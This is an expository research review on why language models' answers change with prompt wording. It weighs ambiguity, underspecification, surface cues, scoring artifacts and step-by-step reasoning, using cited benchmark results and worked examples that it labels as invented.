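A model's own judgment of whether a prompt is ambiguous is simpler to obtain but unreliable. On AmbiEnt, crowd workers judged GPT-4's clarifications correct for 32% of items, compared with about 90% for the dataset's own clarifications. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. When asked to judge ambiguity, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions but also called many clear questions ambiguous.

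When the models were simply required to answer, they typically answered more than 95% of the time and asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) reports that models ask too rarely as conversations get longer, and that reasoning models are not consistently better at handling ambiguity. These studies don't cover the newest models, but any model that answers without asking has to choose one reading, and a slight rewording can affect which one it chooses.

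Sampling a prompt repeatedly measures noise, but consistent answers don't show that the question is clear. Tang and colleagues point out that a model may have learned only one of the valid answers. If it has learned only about the 2016 *Jungle Book*, it will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes a similar problem in programming, where a model given the same underspecified task repeatedly may write programs that all behave the same way. The paper reports a harmful form of this in over 10% of the tasks in MBPP and 32% of those in LiveCodeBench, two benchmarks that researchers had assumed were well specified.

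### Prompts that don't state the task

Pecher and colleagues tested how much sensitivity comes from underspecified prompts. They used ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts for each of three datasets: SST2 (the sentiment of film reviews), AG News (news topics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). The instruction prompts stated the task and the allowed answers. The researchers tested three LLaMA models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and took the allowed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. These are some of the base models' results, showing mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets:

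| Model | Dataset | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | MMLU | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | SST2 | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | MMLU | 37.6 (12.3) | 41.6 (2.2) |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | SST2 | 82.6 (5.1) | 77.6 (11.9) |
| LLaMA-2-13B | AG News | 60.5 (7.6) | 49.4 (3.8) |

The first row shows the most striking improvement, but most of it comes from a few bad prompts. Pecher and colleagues report separate averages for prompts that gave the answer letters a high or low probability. Those averages imply that seven of the minimal prompts scored about 53% and three scored about 22%, slightly worse than guessing. With those three, each letter had an average probability of about 0.02%, so the scoring compared four answers the model was very unlikely to give. They may be the three minimal prompts that end without any words to introduce an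 answer.

With instructions, all three base models did worse on AG News, and two did worse on SST2. Where the spread narrowed, the prompts' layout may be part of the reason. All ten instruction prompts for SST2 end with the review and the word "Sentiment", while the ten minimal prompts end differently from one another, so the instruction prompts were already more alike.

Pecher and colleagues found that adding two solved examples per label was the most consistent remedy. With minimal prompts on SST2, this raised the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B from 84.8% to 95.1% and cut its standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4 points. But it lowered the base version of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 82.6% to 56.6%.

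When the models had to write out the label, base LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 4.1% on SST2 with minimal prompts and 72.7% with instructions. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50%, so the low score must come mostly from replies that didn't contain exactly one of the expected labels. Probes of the middle layers did almost as well with minimal prompts as with instruction prompts, and probe accuracy dropped only in later layers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the minimal prompts mainly affected how the models expressed their answers.

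This evidence is compatible with reliance on surface cues. A model that classified every review by a single keyword would also do better once the prompt limited the answers to "positive" or "negative". Stating the task removes one source of sensitivity, and testers can then check what the answers still depend on. A short statement is better, because *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance.

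### A procedure for testing one item

Suppose a model gives different answers to two wordings of a question. Testers first name the cue they suspect, so that they can't choose one afterwards to fit the results. They can then do the following:

1. Have people answer every version, with each person seeing only one.
2. Sample the model's answer to each version many times.
3. Add a clarifying clause to each version and, separately, an irrelevant clause of the same length.
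4. Make the cue stronger or weaker without changing the correct answer.
5. Make an edit that reverses the correct answer but leaves the cue alone.

If the model gives an answer with frequencies p₁ and p₂ for the two wordings, and there are n samples of each, the standard error of the difference is:

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be noise. If the model always chooses its most likely next word, resampling will show no variation even when two answers are nearly tied, so testers need to sample at random or look at the probabilities.

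The irrelevant clause is a control for the added text, as in CORE-100. For an underspecified prompt, the clarifying clause states the task and the allowed answers. The four explanations make these predictions, where "gap" means the difference between the model's answers to the two wordings:

| Step | Changed meaning | Ambiguity | Underspecification | Surface cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People answer | They agree on each version, but on different answers | They disagree within a version | They disagree about what kind of answer to give | They agree on one answer to both versions |
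| Resampling | Gap exceeds noise | Gap exceeds noise | Gap exceeds noise, often with replies outside the allowed answers | Gap exceeds noise |
| Clarifying clause | Gap remains | Gap closes, and answers follow the stated reading | Gap closes | Gap mostly remains |
| Irrelevant clause | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains, unless the clause alters the cue |
| Changing the cue's strength | Little effect | Little effect once the reading is fixed | Little effect once the task is stated | More errors as the cue gets stronger |
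| Reversing edit | Answer reverses | Answer reverses once the reading is fixed | Answer reverses once the task is stated | Original answer often remains |

The clarifying clause can help a model even with a question that people already find clear, as it did for Llama 4 Scout on CORE-100. So an improvement after clarification is evidence of ambiguity only if people disagreed about the question beforehand.

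### An item that turns out to be ambiguous

The figures in this example and the next are invented. The first prompt is "I have to return my rental. The shop is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" The second begins "My rental is due back" and is otherwise the same. The suspected cue is the short distance, which favours walking. Fifty people answer each version, and the model answers each one 100 times. The table shows the percentage of "drive" answers:

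| Change | People, first wording | People, second wording | Model, first wording | Model, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Add "It's the one I booked online" | 52 | 62 | 33 | 68 |
| Add "It's the van I booked online" | 98 | 98 | 97 | 98 |
| Add "It's the drill I booked online" | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Change 50 metres to 400 | 56 | 62 | 32 | 73 |

The model's gap of 40 points is about six standard errors, so it isn't noise. People are divided on both wordings, because a rental could be a vehicle or something small. Adding the irrelevant clause, which calls the rental only "the one", barely changes the gap. Replacing "one" with "van" or "drill" nearly removes the gap and produces opposite answers, so these two clauses also serve as the reversing edit. Distance has little effect. The wording seems to have influenced whether the model interpreted the rental as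 a vehicle, and neither reading is a mistake.

### An item that turns out to involve a cue

Now suppose another model gets the prompt "I have to return the van I rented. The shop is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" A second wording puts the shop 400 metres away, which weakens the cue but doesn't change the correct answer. The percentages again show how often people and the model answer "drive":

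| Version | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Van, 50 metres | 98 | 22 |
| Van, 400 metres | 98 | 61 |
| Van, 50 metres, "The van is painted white with blue stripes" | 98 | 24 |
| Van, 50 metres, "The van is still parked outside my house" | 100 | 29 |
| Drill instead of van, 50 metres | 2 | 12 |

Almost everyone agrees that the van has to be driven back. A clause saying where the van is parked rules out the possibility that it is already at the shop with only the paperwork left to finish. Yet the model answers "drive" only five points more often with this clause than with one about the van's colour, which is within the noise. It makes far fewer errors when the shop is farther away, as expected if nearness is misleading it.

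Changing the van to a drill reverses the correct answer, but the model's "drive" answers fall only from 22% to 12%, a selectivity of 0.10. The model answers the drill version correctly 88% of the time, mainly because the cue favours the right answer. Ambiguity would not produce this pattern, and neither would underspecification, because the prompt states both options.

### When both causes are present

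Even when a prompt is ambiguous, a surface cue can affect which reading the model chooses. Suppose the first model had answered "drive" to the "my rental" prompt much more often at 400 metres than at 50. It might have been relying on distance as a cue, or it might have used the distance to work out what the speaker meant, as a careful person might. Testers can separate these explanations by adding a clause that says the rental is a van, then varying the distance again. If distance still affects the answer, the model is using it as a cue.

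The size of the remaining effect can mislead, because a nearly certain model has little room to change. If a cue shifts the log-odds of "drive" from −1 to 1, the probability rises from 27% to 73%. The same shift from 3 to 5 raises it only from 95% to 99%. A clarifying clause could therefore seem to remove a cue's effect when it has only made the model more certain. Testers should compare log-odds instead. These should preferably be calculated from the model's own probabilities, because 100 samples can't measure them well when nearly every answer is the same.

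Reliance on surface cues is harder to identify when people follow the same cue as the model. If many people told the driver to walk to the shop, the first step would make a clear question look ambiguous. If nearly everyone did, the wrong answer would look correct. A larger panel wouldn't fix this, because its members could make the same mistake.

One remedy is to ask people to explain their answers and then point out the fact they may have missed. Someone who forgot about the van will probably change their answer, while someone who read the question differently can explain that reading. This works only if the testers know which fact is decisive. Some items will still be in dispute, such as the NoOp problem about planning to donate some of the bread, and testers should either accept both answers to these or leave them out.

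## How much of prompt sensitivity do surface cues explain?

When a model's answer changes and neither ambiguity nor underspecification explains it, a surface cue is still only one possible cause. Brittlebench gives the broadest evidence on which harmless edits matter. Romanou and colleagues made four kinds of edit to popular benchmarks:

- word-level noise, such as typos, extra spaces, and dropped or split words
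- padding, which puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text
- added context, such as a persona for the model or an emotional appeal
- paraphrase, in which GPT-4o rewords the question

The finding that 99.8% of edits kept the necessary information covers only the riskiest word-level noise. The few failures included phrases such as "greater than". Three people rated the paraphrases separately, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

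The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the models lost, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt. Each figure is for the most harmful edit of its kind:

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level noise | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
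| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude lost 6.5 points when the text had runs of up to ten extra spaces at random places. It lost 4.3 points with typos, although the typo setting was harsh and gave each word a 50% chance of an error.

### Why mild paraphrase effects matter

Paraphrase did the least damage of any edit for most of these models. This counts against a broad version of the surface-cue explanation, which holds that models answer most questions from their wording. If they did, paraphrase should do more damage than most other edits, because it replaces familiar words and sentence patterns. The extra damage from typos probably doesn't come from hiding keywords, since a synonym can hide a keyword too.

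Only about two points of GPT-5's 5.7-point loss from paraphrase are specific to rewording, so the model is less of an exception than it looks. It lost at least 3.5 points under every edit except padding, including 4.0 from adding a persona and 3.7 from putting spaces around punctuation, neither of which replaces any words in the question. The two-point estimate is itself uncertain, because the confidence interval for the paraphrase loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

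Model-written paraphrases may understate the effect. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising their language, or that models may handle model-written text better. They cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found that human-written paraphrases of instructions consistently lowered performance. GPT-4o may also have kept the exam questions' technical terms, which often have no synonyms.

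Some surface cues remain in any faithful paraphrase. However someone rewords the car-wash question, the car wash is still 50 metres away, and a model that relies on distance will keep recommending walking. Such a heuristic causes errors but little sensitivity to rewording. If a model's answers stay the same under paraphrase, that is therefore evidence against reliance on particular words or sentence patterns, but not against surface heuristics in general.

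### Splitting the variance

An average loss can also hide changes in individual answers. Romanou and colleagues therefore score each answer as 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and split the variance of the scores into two parts:

total variance = item variance + prompt variance

Item variance measures how much the questions' average scores differ from one another. Prompt variance measures how much the score for a single question varies between wordings, averaged over all the questions. Here is an invented example:

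| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Average | Variance between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The prompt variance is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. The variance of the four averages is also 0.125, so the prompt accounts for half of the total variance, even though accuracy is 50% with every wording.

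The prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in Claude and GPT-5. These shares are upper bounds on the effect of wording, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and could not separate that effect from random variation between runs. Harsher edits would also have raised the shares.

The split doesn't identify a cause. Question C might have failed because the typos and the paraphrase both removed a keyword, and the top answers to question D might have been nearly tied. In Romanou and colleagues' coding tests, word-level noise cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because models copied the damaged words into their programs, where "numbe r" is an error. That drop counts as prompt sensitivity even though copying a damaged word is not a surface heuristic.

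### Meaningless text can change answers

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, left the questions unchanged and put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, such as random strings of three to eight letters, in front of them. Each model answered each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it. They measured instability as the average size of the change in a question's accuracy, ignoring its direction, and subtracted an estimate of what random sampling would produce. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam benchmark, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting:

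| Model | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

DeepSeek's average accuracy hardly changed, but only because its gains on some questions offset its losses on others. Even ten tokens of made-up words noticeably affected the GPT models.

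It's hard to see how a cue related to the task could explain this. The made-up words have no connection with any answer, and they leave every cue in the question in place. The changes also had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, and the most affected questions overlapped little more than chance would predict. If the affected questions shared a misleading feature that models generally learn, the same questions should have been unstable across models.

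A cue could still play an indirect part. If a cue and the task structure favour different answers with nearly equal strength in a model, any disturbance might change the model's answer. The questions on which the two are nearly equal might differ between models. To test this, researchers could put made-up words in front of the car-wash question and similar ones, and check whether the new errors match the cue's answer more often than chance would predict.

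Ambiguity doesn't seem to be the cause either, since Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the size of the changes and how ambiguous a question was. But they used language models to judge ambiguity, and models are unreliable at this.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Many of the best-known figures on prompt sensitivity come from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). They changed only prompt formatting, such as capitalization, spacing, and the punctuation between a label and its text. Their tool, FormatSpread, searches for the formats with the highest and lowest accuracy and reports the difference. Across 53 tasks, the median difference between the best and worst of ten randomly chosen formats was 7.5 points. The largest difference they reported was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

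"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" calls formatting choices, such as the use of a colon, spurious features. But a colon is a surface cue in the sense used here only if it points towards a particular answer. None of the format changes altered the words in the question, so word overlap and keywords cannot explain the differences in accuracy. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so a cue shared by all the models is also unlikely.

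Sclar and colleagues mostly scored a model by which of the allowed answers it gave the highest probability. Hua and colleagues showed that measured prompt sensitivity can depend heavily on this scoring method. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged Gemma's written replies, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

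On the MATH benchmark, a rule-based program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. The problem is therefore rigid scoring, which a careful program can avoid. The ARC-Challenge comparison also changed whether the model wrote a reply or ranked options, so some of the 28 points may reflect a real difference in behaviour.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of evaluation. This seems right about average scores, but their own human evaluation found that individual answers often changed. People judged replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, this happened 48% of the time. The models always chose their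 most likely next word, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes.

### Testing three rival causes

Rigid scoring and random sampling can be ruled out by rescoring the replies and repeating the runs. Three other causes need tests of their own:

| Rival cause | Test | Prediction if the rival is right | Prediction if a surface cue is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token splitting | Split the same text into different tokens | Answers change | Answers stay the same, because the text is the same |
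| Nearly tied answers | Compare the changed answers with the model's original margin between the options | Changes cluster where the margin was small and go in both directions | Changes favour the answer the cue points to, even where the margin was large |
| Format overfitting | Move the same questions into and out of a benchmark's usual layout | Accuracy falls on the way out and rises on the way in | Accuracy stays about the same if the cue does |

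The earlier finding that performance changes when the same text is tokenized differently shows that token splitting has some effect. But token splitting probably doesn't explain most of the damage from typos. Inserting spaces inside words also changes their tokens, yet in Brittlebench it lowered Qwen3-32B's performance by only 0.5 points, compared with 7.5 for typos. The comparison is not exact, because the typo setting affected more of the words. The two explanations can overlap, because a model that relies on a keyword may fail to detect it when its tokens change.

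Zhang and colleagues' results partly support the near-tie explanation. Answers tended to change more on questions where a model was least certain, and uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. But the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was only 0.21 when they measured the two in separate runs. The correlation also persisted when they measured the change in log-odds, which suggests that the made-up words had a stronger effect on uncertain questions, in addition to those questions being closer to the point where the answer switches.

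GPT-5's results in Brittlebench look somewhat like format overfitting, since nearly every change to the original text lowered its accuracy. But nobody tested whether restoring the original text raised accuracy again, and one set of runs can't rule out an unusually good score on the originals. Overfitting to a format can also produce a surface cue. Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superfluous Instruction* that the templates used to train models often contain phrases that are typical of a task but don't convey its meaning, and that models may learn biases from them.

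### Has anyone divided sensitivity among its causes?

None of these studies measures how much of prompt sensitivity surface cues explain. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), comes closest to giving a single percentage. It attributes 54% of the variability in results on individual examples to the interaction between the template and the example, meaning that a template that helps with one question hurts with another. A surface cue could produce that pattern, but so could a near tie or an unlucky token split.

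Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, gave seven models a much simpler task. They asked whether a word was in a short list, using more than 60 million prompts in all. When the word was absent, the models wrongly said it was present 1.16% of the time if it had been removed from that list, and 0.75% if it came from a different one. A removed word usually resembles those that remain, as "Hearts" resembles "Clubs" and "Spades", so the difference suggests that resemblance acts as a surface cue alongside other influences.

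If the 0.75% is the error rate without this cue, resemblance accounts for about a third of the errors on removed words. But one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, made most of those errors, and in two of the seven models the difference was slightly reversed. The order of the list also mattered. Llama-3.3-70B correctly denied that "East" was among "Hearts, Clubs, Spades", but got the question wrong when "Clubs" and "Spades" swapped places, even though the words and their resemblance to "East" stayed the same.

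Reliance on particular words therefore probably explains only a small part of strong models' prompt sensitivity on the exam questions in most of these benchmarks. The explanation is more plausible when an edit changes the strength of a known cue. For example, models did better on everyday choices after researchers weakened a misleading cue such as distance.

Researchers would have to apply all the tests to the same set of changed answers to find what percentage surface cues explain. They would rescore each reply, repeat the run, split the text into different tokens, and vary the suspected cue while keeping everything else fixed. The shares could add up to more than 100%, because a weak cue may change an answer only when the options are nearly tied, and removing either the cue or the near-tie would prevent the change.

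## Does step-by-step reasoning reduce errors from surface cues?

A language model can be prompted or trained to reason step by step. When a prompt includes a line such as "Think step by step", most models write out some working (a chain of thought) before the answer. The training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many chains of thought for problems with known answers, and the chains that end in a right answer become more likely. A model trained to reason step by step is called a reasoning model.

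Step-by-step reasoning can affect the answer because a model predicts each word from all the text before it, including its own. If it writes "the car has to be at the car wash", it states a constraint that the prompt left unstated, and stating constraints helped the weaker models on CORE-100, the test of 100 paired scenarios. But a model that already favours walking may write that 50 metres is too short a distance to be worth starting the engine, which repeats the surface cue and justifies it.

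In an invented example, a model recommends driving 90% of the time when its reasoning includes the fact that the car has to be there, and 20% of the time otherwise. If 40% of its answers include this fact, it recommends driving 48% of the time (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20%). A prompt that raised that 40% to 90% would raise the recommendations to 83%. But if the model then included the same statement just as often when the errand was to buy a gift card, it would recommend driving 83% of the time there too, and its selectivity would be zero despite the apparent improvement. The model becomes more selective only if its reasoning includes the constraint more often when it applies than when it doesn't, or if the constraint affects the recommendation more when it applies.

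### Altered versions of famous puzzles

*Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, with details changed so that the familiar answer no longer fits. In one puzzle, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog reaches him without using the bridge or getting any of its fur wet. The usual answer is that the river is frozen. In the variant, the day is hot and rainy and the man is soaked, so the intended answer is apparently that the dog has no fur.

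The best models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 59.7% right and GPT-4o got 29.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 got 54.4% and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3%. For the OpenAI and Google pairs, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also counted how often the two models agreed:

| Pair | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong |
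|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4o | 41 | 48 | 3 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | 54 | 33 | 18 | 44 |

GPT-4o solved almost nothing that o3 missed, but the Gemini result is much less clear. If the two models were equally good, their 51 disagreements would split about evenly. The actual split of 33 to 18 is only about two standard errors from even.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues present these as comparisons between "thinking" and "non-thinking" models, but the models in each pair also differ in other ways. They report giving every model a chain-of-thought prompt, so GPT-4o also wrote out reasoning steps. The comparison is therefore closer to one between models trained to reason and models prompted to reason than to one between reasoning and no reasoning.

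The results for small open-weight models are another reason for caution. Qwen 2.5 7B, which is not a reasoning model, got 49.7% of the variants right, 20 percentage points more than GPT-4o. Some of the gap between o3 and GPT-4o may therefore come from GPT-4o being unusually bad at these puzzles. A language model graded the small models' answers, whereas people graded the ones above, but the automatic grades matched human ones about 96% of the time.

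### Probability problems with a tempting wrong answer

*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight newer models, each with and without chain of thought, on 50 standard textbook exercises and 20 counterintuitive problems. In the counterintuitive problems, the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Average accuracy was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones.

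Those averages combine the runs with and without reasoning, so isolating the effect of reasoning requires comparing the two kinds of run within each model. Reasoning made little difference on the standard exercises, where most models were already close to perfect, but it made more difference on the counterintuitive problems. Mistral Large 3 was the one notable exception. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking had the best score on the counterintuitive problems, 0.84.

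Counterintuitive problems may be harder in themselves, so Avena and colleagues also compared famous paradoxes with disguised versions that had the same structure. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions, and the models that did worst were mostly running without chain of thought. This is oversensitivity, because the disguise removed the familiar wording without changing the mathematics. The drop may understate the effect, because some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the disguise.

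One item reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host opens another door that hides no car. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three. In the new version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is worth more than the car. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, randomly opens another door that hides a sheep and reveals the ordinary one, which makes staying the better choice.

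| Behind the contestant's door | Chance | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The probability that the contestant already has the valuable sheep is (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the contestant should not switch. Several models still said to switch. This is the same error as in the altered puzzles, and here anyone can check the correct answer.

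### Asking for reasoning on paired scenarios

Neither of these studies measured selectivity. Li and colleagues did, for three prompts on CORE-100. One told the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to be achieved, and one to break the goal into steps or resources. They fixed the analysis in advance. The table shows the change in selectivity:

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
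|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Only the last figure is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. DeepSeek R1 chose the cautious action 3.3 points more often when the constraint applied and 0.9 points less often when it didn't, a small improvement in both cases. Listing the conditions had the opposite effect on GPT-5.4, which barely changed its answers when the constraint applied but chose the cautious action 4.9 points more often when it didn't.

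A fourth prompt instructed the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. Li and colleagues analysed it separately because it hints at what the test measures. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy barely changed when the constraint applied, but it chose the cautious action 31 points more often when no constraint applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

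These results are weaker evidence against step-by-step reasoning than they look. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B are reasoning models, so they already think step by step without being prompted to. CORE-100 also requires the choice on the first line of the reply, and the new prompts only added a sentence before the question. If the format stayed the same, as Li and colleagues' description implies, a model without a separate space for reasoning had to choose before it wrote out any reasoning, so that reasoning could not change its choice.

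On HOB, the larger and less tightly controlled benchmark, models answered in their own words and could write the list of conditions first. There, the same instruction seemed to help two of the three models tested. These are the percentages of scenarios that each model got right in all ten attempts:

| Model | Constraint applies: before | After | Constraint removed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
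| GPT-5.4 | 71.8 | 82.4 | 58.9 | 70.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9 | 57.0 | 28.4 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.5 | 84.5 | 60.3 | 61.7 |

Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose while it got worse at the questions the prompt was supposed to fix, which Li and colleagues treat as a warning. But it gained three times as much on the other version of the questions as it lost on this one, so its average over the two versions rose from about 48% to 58%. GPT-5.4 improved on both versions. HOB's grades are less reliable for scenarios without a constraint, and the scenarios in each pair differ in more than the decisive fact. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement between the two benchmarks to any one difference. The chance to reason before answering is a plausible explanation, and running CORE-100 with the answer on the last line would test it.

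In *Phantom Recall*, adding restrictive instructions such as "Do not make assumptions about missing information" also raised the accuracy of five small open-weight models on the altered puzzles by 4.7 to 10.1 points. But a similar instruction for the altered Chinese word problems made some models too strict on the original problems, so the gain on altered puzzles alone doesn't show whether the models were reading more carefully.

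### Does more thinking help?

Some developers let users set how many tokens a reasoning model may spend on its working. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman varied this budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens for four models, using 100 scenarios from HOB. They compared the results with ordinary runs in which they had set no budget. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

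| Model | Constraint applies: ordinary run | 256 tokens | 16,384 tokens | Constraint removed: ordinary run | 256 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 89 | 87 | 60 | 4 | −2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 21 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 87 | 87 | 78 | 22 | 21 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85 | 83 | 83 | 76 | 17 | 20 |

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning makes all four models apply constraints that aren't there. If this were right, reasoning would be nearly useless on such questions, because a model that reasoned at all would nearly always recommend driving to buy the gift card.

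There are good reasons not to believe it. An accuracy of −2% is impossible, so at least one figure is wrong. More importantly, DeepSeek R1 has no budget setting. Li, Krishnan and Padman recorded the budget they had requested, but it had no effect, and R1 writes a chain of thought whether or not it is asked to. Its ordinary run and its budget runs therefore used the same model in the same way, so thinking can't explain why its accuracy without the constraint fell from 76% to about 20%.

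Grading might explain these scores. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, marked all the answers. If it treated the hidden constraint as always applying, as GPT-5.4 did in the CORE-100 grading test, it would produce scores much like these. This remains a conjecture, because Li, Krishnan and Padman don't print the judge's instructions, and grading could be the whole explanation only if the judge graded the ordinary runs differently.

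Their results for prompts support the same conclusion. They report that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's accuracy on constraint-free scenarios by 57 points. On CORE-100, where a program read the choices, a similar request lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points. The scenarios differ, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The left half of the table, where the constraint really applies, shows no gain from longer thinking. This half is more reliable because a judge that wrongly assumes the constraint would not distort its results. However, the range of budgets was narrower than it looks, because Claude's minimum is 1,024 tokens and GPT-5.4 offers only three levels of effort for the whole range. A budget is also only an upper limit, and a model may settle a question about a car wash long before reaching it. Li and colleagues did not vary the budget on CORE-100,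 so their results don't show whether more thinking improves selectivity.

### Training can reward the shortcut

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards the final answer. If a surface heuristic reliably produces right answers on the training problems, a chain of thought that relies on it receives the same reward as one that works through the problem.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies training for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. A typical question describes people entering and leaving a room while someone moves an object, then asks where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the object is. In one dataset, Hi-ToM, a simple rule answers 95% of the questions correctly. The rule gives the object's location when the first person named in the question left, ignoring what anyone believes about anyone else.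 On the most deeply nested questions, it is right 99% of the time.

Researchers looked for shortcuts in eight popular datasets by asking a language model to propose rules and testing each rule on unseen questions. They also measured how well simple features, such as an option's length, predicted the right answer. Four of the datasets had serious shortcuts.

Zhong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM, one of the four, in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning showed the model the right answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for right answers, either with a chain of thought or without one. In the version with a chain, the model earned one point for a correct answer and one for putting its working and answer in the required format, whatever the working said. They repeated the training on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcuts. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter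 model, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | No training | Supervised | Reinforcement, no working | Reinforcement, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | ExploreToM | 62.0 | 95.8 | 96.1 | 94.3 |
| ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 35.3 |
| OpenToM | OpenToM | 46.4 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 89.1 |

Zhong and colleagues found that a model trained on data containing shortcuts did very well on the same kind of question but worse than before on another dataset. Reasoning step by step did almost nothing to prevent this. Supervised fine-tuning had the same effect, so they attribute it to the data rather than the training method.

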